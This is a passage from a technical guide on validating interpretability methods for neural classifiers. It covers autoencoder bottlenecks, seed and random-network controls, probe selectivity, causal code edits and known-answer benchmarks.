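States from rare classes are easy to identify for extra weight, but states from unusual phrases are not. One way to find the unusual phrases is to insert the bottleneck and collect the training sequences whose predicted labels change. The analyst can then give the states from these sequences more weight in the next round of training. This may increase the error on common states because a narrow code has limited capacity, so the analyst should recheck the common classes after each round. The final test should use new sequences.

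### Fine-tuning the classifier

The last resort is to fine-tune the classifier with the bottleneck in place. In the counting task, this brought the policy that had fallen to 78% back to 100%. Danesh and colleagues describe the procedure as imitation learning, so the fine-tuned classifier may reproduce the original's answers while storing information differently.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the bottleneck keeps only the first coordinate and the original classifier stores its evidence in the second. During fine-tuning, the classifier could learn to store the evidence in the first coordinate, where it survives the bottleneck. Agreement with the original might then reach 100%, but an analyst who studied the modified network would look for the original's evidence in the wrong place.

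A report should give the scores before and after fine-tuning, and treat only the earlier scores as evidence about the original network. The analyst can also move the bottleneck from the fine-tuned network into the original classifier. If agreement is still high, the bottleneck itself has improved and may describe the original well. If agreement drops, the classifier has probably changed to suit the bottleneck. Freezing the classifier and training only the encoder and decoder avoids this uncertainty, but may not restore as much of the score. Braun and colleagues were able to do this in GPT-2 small, whereas Tamkin and colleagues, in earlier work on a similar discrete code, had to train the model as well to get adequate performance.

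## Testing whether the structure belongs to the classifier

A bottleneck can pass every insertion test and still show structure that the classifier lacks. These tests depend only on the rebuilt states, so any two codes that decode to the same states get the same result, even if only one shows clear clusters when plotted.

### Many codes for the same states

As with the invertible matrices in the linear case, an analyst can apply any invertible function T after the encoder and undo it before the decoder without changing any rebuilt state:

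D(T⁻¹(T(E(h)))) = D(E(h))

Suppose the codes of a classifier's states are spread evenly over a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Let T take the cube root of each coordinate, so that the new decoder first cubes them to recover the original codes. A coordinate of 0.125 becomes 0.5, so only 12.5% of the values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with 50% before. The share of points with both coordinates outside that range rises from 25% to 77%. The new plot shows four dense groups in the corners, although the classifier's states and answers are the same.

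Distances between codes are just as easy to change. If three states have the codes (0, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.3), the third is the nearest neighbour of the first. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 moves the third state to (0, 3), so the second state becomes the nearest neighbour of the first. K-means and the silhouette score both depend on these distances.

Some properties stay the same for any choice of T. Two states share a code after T exactly when they shared one before. If T and its inverse are smooth, the number of dimensions and the eigenvalues at a fixed point also stay the same. Let the matrix M describe small movements of the code near the fixed point, and let J be the matrix of T's partial derivatives there. In the new code, the same movements have the matrix J M J⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as M. A time constant of 100 words therefore doesn't depend on the choice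 of code, but the shape of a cluster may.

Further constraints can fix the axes. PCA determines each axis up to its sign unless two variances are equal. The standard Gaussian prior of a variational autoencoder is unchanged by rotation, so it does not fix the axes. A sparsity penalty favours some axes because a rotation usually makes more units active. In a quantized bottleneck, one can swap a unit's −1 and 1 values and adjust the decoder to match, so interpreting −1 as a negative influence requires separate evidence.

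These constraints make a code easier to reproduce, but they come from the analyst, not the classifier. PCA, for example, finds perpendicular axes in any data. A safer way to compare two states is to measure the distance between their decoded versions, or the difference between the class scores they produce, since T affects neither.

### Other seeds and other widths

The easiest check is to retrain the autoencoder from different random starting weights. For a narrow continuous code, the analyst fits a linear map with an offset from one run's code to another's, then measures how much of the variance it explains on held-out sequences. The fit has to hold in both directions, because a code that stores extra quantities can predict a smaller code without being predictable from it.

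Even a good fit doesn't guarantee that two codes have the same clusters. In the cube-root example, a straight line explains 92% of the variance of each new coordinate, but only the new plot shows four groups. The analyst should therefore repeat the clustering for each run and compare which sequences fall in the same cluster.

Discrete codes allow an exact comparison. The minimized machines from different runs should be identical except for the names of their states, and a program can check this. The result should also hold across code widths, as it did for the "000" language, where Koul and colleagues obtained four states with both 8 and 16 code units.

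Individual units in sparse autoencoders often fail this check. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 units, on vectors from a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

The units have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the units once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the units were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 units on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the small model, about 35% of the units in a typical run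 had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Overlap fell with more units or with more units active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total activity were more stable than those using the top-k rule. An analyst who wants reproducible units therefore has some reason to prefer a small code and the penalty, even though the penalty shrinks activities.

A unit with a convincing description may not be reproducible. One unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the units usefully divide the space of activations but are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

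Young found that the number of atoms of each type was more stable across seeds than the atoms themselves. In the main WriteSAE run, 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on the validation data. Young divided them into 222 "registers", whose directions resemble the model's own memory writes, and 94 "bundles", whose directions do not. The number of each type typically varied by 4% to 12% between seeds, but under 1% of individual atoms had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9. This figure isn't comparable with the 42% above, which used a much looser threshold of 0.7.

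The recurring counts are also limited evidence that the two types matter to the model. The registers averaged a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the model's writes. In the replacement test, registers beat deletion at 91.4% of positions and bundles did so at 89.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Two codes whose units overlap little may still capture the same information about the state as a whole. If 50 sparse units divide up a plane, another run may place its 50 directions at other angles and describe the same plane equally well. The analyst can then make claims about the plane, but not about individual units.

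Agreement can also be misleading, since PCA gives the same axes every time, even on noise. Paulo and Belrose point to earlier work that matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The autoencoders used in that work had all started from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depended on this.

An analyst can also retrain the classifier from a new seed to test the broader claim that other networks solve the task in the same way. If they don't, the description of the original classifier may still be correct.

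### Untrained networks

Agreement between seeds may come from the data or from the classifier's architecture, so the analyst should repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. The repeat should use the same sequences and an autoencoder of the same width and training length.

Some apparent findings fail this comparison because they also hold for untrained networks. In Conneau and colleagues' test of word content, codes from an untrained encoder did slightly better than codes from a trained sentence classifier. The low dimension of the sentiment networks' states passes the comparison. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the states of an untrained network spread over many more dimensions.

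Even untrained recurrent networks tend to group inputs by their endings, so a plot of an untrained GRU's code for the "000" language could already show three of the four situations. The fourth, in which "000" has already occurred, is a better test because the network has to retain that information however many symbols follow. The analyst can use pairs of strings that have the same last 20 symbols, where only one string contains "000". A trained network should separate the two strings, and an untrained one usually will not.

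Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had its original starting weights or weights redrawn at random. They also replaced the trained model's word vectors with noise drawn anew each time a word occurred.

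A language model wrote a description of what activates each unit, then used it to judge whether marked words in other texts activated that unit. The unit's score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, while the noise version scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest models and narrower in the larger ones. Reconstruction measures also often failed to distinguish trained models from random ones.

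A simple explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and random layers preserve much of it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possibility and say random networks might also create such structure. Either way, a readable unit may describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

One measure did differ between the trained and random models. This was the entropy of each unit's activity over different words, which is low if the unit responds to only one or a few. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, so units there depended less on particular words. It stayed lower in the random models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides another such measure. It fits sparse codes to both the input and the output of a layer and examines how strongly each output unit depends on each input unit. Far fewer of these dependencies were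 substantial in trained networks than in networks with random weights.

The results of this test depend on how the weights are randomised. When Heap and colleagues redrew each weight matrix with the mean and variance of the trained one, the results were closer to the trained model's than those from the original starting weights. In a recurrent classifier, the scale of the recurrent weights also affects how long the state retains old inputs. An analyst should try both versions, because if the trained model is compared only with its starting weights, a difference may only reflect the larger weights after training.

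### Shuffled labels

Training on shuffled labels controls for the effects of training itself. The analyst randomly reassigns the training labels, trains a new classifier with the same settings and repeats the analysis. If the same structure appears, it doesn't depend on the rule that connects sequences to their correct labels.

To fit random labels, a control network has to memorise individual sequences, which may require more dimensions than the real task, but if it fails to fit them, it may stay close to its starting weights. The analysis should therefore report the control network's training accuracy so that readers know which case applies.

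Shuffling the labels can also test a plot without any retraining. The analyst calculates the silhouette score of the classes in the code, then shuffles the labels among the sequences 999 times and recalculates the score each time. If the code had no relation to the labels, the real score would exceed all 999 shuffled scores about once in 1,000 attempts. Passing this test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the structure comes from training, because an untrained network's states also depend on the sequence and may be related to the labels.

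### Control tasks for probes

A probe needs a control of its own, because it may learn the property from its training examples instead of finding it in the state. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without using any information the network encodes about the word's role in the sentence.

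*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a measure of this called selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. For the control task, the analyst gives every distinct word a random label, uses that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on random labels has a selectivity of 25 points. If a larger probe scores 96% and 90%, its selectivity is only 6 points, so its slightly higher accuracy is less informative about the state.

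Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers. The linear probes were about as accurate at predicting parts of speech, but less accurate at predicting grammatical links between words. Design changes could make the probes with hidden layers more selective with a small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of restricting them, often did not help.

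*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later disputed what the control measures, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore memorises words, so the control task is quite unlike the real one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave the wrong ranking. Its probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper had shown the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the false assumption that a network's vectors can't contain the answer to a random task. The vectors contain the word's identity, which determines its random label. The same problem arises when probing a recurrent classifier's state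 just after it reads a word.

Measuring description length avoids some of these difficulties. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed for the probe itself. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs many bits, so it scores badly even if its accuracy is high. The paper argues that with this measure the analyst does not need to tune the probe for selectivity.

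In recurrent networks, a probe can also appear to succeed by using position in the sequence. Suppose a probe has to tell whether a random string of zeros and ones already contains "000". After three symbols, 12.5% of strings do, and after 20 symbols, 79% do. A probe that could read only the step number would be right 71% of the time over the first 20 steps, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Almost any recurrent state that changes steadily over time would let a probe read the step number.

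*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for this problem. Its probes predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run will recover the correct answer. States from early positions succeed more often than those from later positions. One control assigns each position a random label shared by all its states, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying a state's position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate.

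All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they were using more than position. The same shuffle would also suit the "000" probe, because it removes any relation between state and label within a step but leaves the 12.5% and the 79% unchanged.

### Changing one value of the code

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the classifier uses a code value as the interpretation claims, the analyst predicts what changing the value will do, then changes it.

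1. Choose a sequence and a step that played no part in forming the interpretation, and encode the full hidden state h as z.
2. Change one code value to get z′, and write down the label the classifier should give at the end.
3. Compute the edited state h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z). This applies the change but keeps the part of h that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.
4. Let the classifier read the rest of the sequence from h′, and compare its label with the prediction.
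5. Repeat with random changes to the state of the same length as h′ − h.

For a quantized code, it is better to insert D(z′) directly and compare the result with that of inserting D(z), because adding back the original reconstruction error could move the state out of the region assigned to the new code.

Suppose a string without "000" ends in one zero, and the analyst replaces its code with the code for two zeros. There are 16 possible four-symbol continuations.

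| Continuation | Number | Original label | Predicted label after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with 00 | 4 | Reject | Reject |
| Starts with 01 | 4 | Accept | Reject |
| 1000 | 1 | Reject | Reject |
| Any other that starts with 1 | 7 | Accept | Accept |

The edit should change the classifier's decision on four continuations and leave the other 12 alone. An analyst who predicted no change would be right in 75% of cases, so the overall success rate should be compared with that figure. Scoring the four expected changes separately from the 12 expected non-changes is more informative. For example, an edit that damages the state and makes the classifier reject everything would get all four changes right but fail on seven of the other 12.

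For a classifier that adds up evidence, researchers can predict the size of the effect of changing the code. If the readout and the decoder are linear, the effect of changing the last state's code follows directly from the weights, so confirming it shows only that the software works. A real test is to change the code many words earlier and use the time constant to predict how much of the change will remain at the end.

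Young tested predictions of this kind in a recurrent language model. Changing the memory at a single position moved the chosen token's score in the predicted direction in 84.6% of the tested combinations of atom, token and context. Guessing the direction would be right about half the time.

Young also made much larger changes while the model was generating text, writing a chosen direction into three consecutive memory positions at three times the size of the model's own write. Tokens that had originally ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in 100% of continuations, up from 33.3%. This is good evidence that the direction can control the output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally operates, because its own writes are not usually that large.

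### Decoded states the network never visits

An edited code may decode to a state that no sequence produces. The classifier will still give an answer, but training never shaped its behaviour there. A prediction based on the interpretation may therefore fail because of the edit, even if the interpretation is right, or succeed by coincidence.

In the half circle of states (cos θ, sin θ), the top state is (0, 1). If an analyst using PCA sets only the second coordinate to 0, the result is the centre of the circle, at a distance of 1 from every state the network visits. An autoencoder that stores θ avoids this problem, since every value of θ in the range decodes to a point on the curve. But with two or more code units, even a nonlinear code can have combinations of values that never occur.

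An atom that normally works as a replacement can fail at an unusual size. At its normal activity, one of Young's atoms worked about as well as the others, beating deletion at 93.3% of positions. When Young enlarged it to the size of the model's own write, the KL divergence rose to about 13 times that of deletion. Atoms that were better aligned with the model's writes still beat deletion at that size.

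The safest edits use a code that the classifier produced at the same step of another sequence. To test a single code value, the analyst can look for two sequences whose codes differ mainly in that value and copy it from one to the other. If no such pair exists, the network may never change that value without changing others, and the edit would create a code that does not occur naturally.

The analyst should also measure the distance from each edited state to the nearest recorded state, and compare it with the same distance for unedited held-out states. If held-out states are typically 0.1 from their nearest neighbour and edited ones are 1.5 away, the results are weak evidence about the network's normal behaviour. It also helps to encode the edited state again, which should return roughly the code that the analyst chose. This check isn't sufficient by itself, because the encoder can recover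 the code even from a state that the network never visits.

A useful check is to compare the edit with a change to the input. In the "000" example, adding a real zero to the string should put the network in nearly the same state as the edit and lead to the same answers afterward. If the two agree, the edit has probably reproduced a change that the classifier normally makes. If only the edit changes the answer as predicted, it may work through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

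### Systems with known answers

Researchers can test whether the method finds the right answer by applying it to a system they already understand. Checks on a real classifier can't show this, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. For finite-state machines, researchers use the Tomita languages. For continuous states, much of the evidence comes from neuroscience, where researchers fit sequence autoencoders to recordings of neurons.

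Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, simulated several chaotic systems with known equations. Three of the systems were three-dimensional. The researchers converted each path into the firing rates of 10 simulated neurons and drew random spikes from those rates. A sequence autoencoder took the spikes as input in segments of 70 steps and reconstructed the rates.

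They compared a GRU decoder with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a small feedforward network calculates the change in the state and adds it to the old state. This network can be made larger even when the state has only three numbers, while the capacity of a GRU depends on the size of its state.

Two scores measured success. Rate R² is the share of variance in the true firing rates that the model explains. State R² is the share of variance in the model's states that a linear map with an offset predicts from the true states, so it falls when the model adds activity that the real system lacks.

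On the Arneodo system, a GRU needed 10 dimensions to rebuild the rates as accurately as the differential equation model did with three. Larger GRUs rebuilt the rates accurately, but their state R² never exceeded 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the differential equation model. The large GRUs also had many directions, absent from the real system, in which states converged on a fixed point. An analyst who read the GRU's states as a description of the system would have attributed some of the GRU's own structure to the system.

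On the Lorenz system, differential equation models with five or ten dimensions rebuilt the data better than those with the correct three, so choosing the best reconstruction would have given the wrong dimension. No model recovered a fixed point that lay far from the simulated paths. In further tests, the feedforward network and adding the change to the old state both mattered, but continuous time did not.

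These models face a harder problem than an analyst with a trained classifier, because they have to infer hidden states from noisy spikes, often without knowing the system's inputs. The analyst can record the classifier's full state, knows every input, and can run the update function F from any starting point. The low state R² of the GRUs is therefore a reason for caution when interpreting the internal states of a sequence autoencoder, but it can't be used to estimate how often a state autoencoder will fail.

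Known equations do not perform a task, so Versteeg, McCart and colleagues use trained networks as the known systems in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026). They train a recurrent network on a task, simulate spikes from its hidden units, fit a second model to the spikes, and compare that model's states with the network's. An earlier version appeared as *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025).

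In the simplest task, the network remembers whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. The trained network stores the eight possible memories as stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. The researchers fitted 35 differential equation models, with between two and 64 dimensions, to its spikes. The smallest models failed to reconstruct the activity, while the larger ones increasingly added features that the task network did not have.

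Choosing a model by how well it reconstructs firing rates can favor models with less accurate states. In a task based on memory in the hippocampus, the task network stored a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation. As the fitted models grew, rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The models' states wrongly suggested that the network stored the stimulus in its average firing rates.

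The benchmark also includes cycle-consistency, a measure that doesn't require the true states. It tests whether a linear map can recover the model's states from the firing rates the model predicts. If part of the state has no effect on the rates, the map can't recover that part, which may be an artifact of the model. In the three-channel task, cycle-consistency closely followed state R². However, a model can still pass the test with an artifact that changes the rates very slightly.

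An analyst can test a state autoencoder by changing each code unit over its normal range and measuring how far the decoded state moves. If the decoded state hardly moves, the unit may contain patterns that look meaningful in a plot but describe nothing in the classifier.

When the inputs also had to be inferred, some fitted models reproduced the activity almost perfectly but had none of the fixed points at the corners of the cube. In these models, a continuous external input maintained the memory. Someone analyzing a classifier can avoid this error by including the known inputs in any model of how its states change. The Koopman matrix that Naiman and Azencot fitted leaves out the inputs, so an analyst using it could make the opposite mistake and attribute the effect of words to the network's own dynamics.

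In *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton senior thesis, Duran Urriago (2025) tested the benchmark's measures on a task in which the network weighs two streams of clicks. Rate R² and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how two systems change over time, were reliable across models. State R² and cycle-consistency were reliable only for models with few dimensions. This limits their usefulness because they are meant to detect invented features, which are more common in larger models.

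The thesis also found that models could fit the data without preserving the task network's time constants. Someone analysing a classifier should therefore calculate time constants from F itself, not from a second network fitted to the states.

DSA has had known-answer tests of its own. It fits a matrix to each system that maps a short history of states to the next, then finds the rotation or reflection C that makes the two matrices most alike:

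distance = min over C of ||A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹||

Two systems that differ only by a rotation therefore have a DSA distance of zero. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with two measures that use only the shape of the trajectories. When they mixed the same Lorenz path with different noise and reduced the noise in stages, the DSA distance changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 and 0.045 for the other two measures. They describe DSA's advantage as very slight.

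Guilhot and colleagues got a clearer result from their test on recurrent networks. Some networks had practised parts of a combined task before learning the whole, and those that had practised more parts were expected to be more similar to a network trained on the whole task. Only DSA put them in that order. But the expected order comes from earlier research on similar networks, so it is less certain than the correct answer in the Lorenz test. Of the methods compared, DSA also gave the values furthest from zero for systems with the same underlying path, so its distances are more useful for ranking pairs than for deciding whether two networks work in the same way.

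An analyst can build a simpler known-answer test from the classifier's own recordings. One artificial dataset is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the recorded states, so it has no separate clusters. Another has a known number of clusters, with noise about the same size as the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the full procedure reports clusters in the Gaussian data or misses those in the other dataset, the clusters it finds in the real states are not yet good evidence about the classifier.
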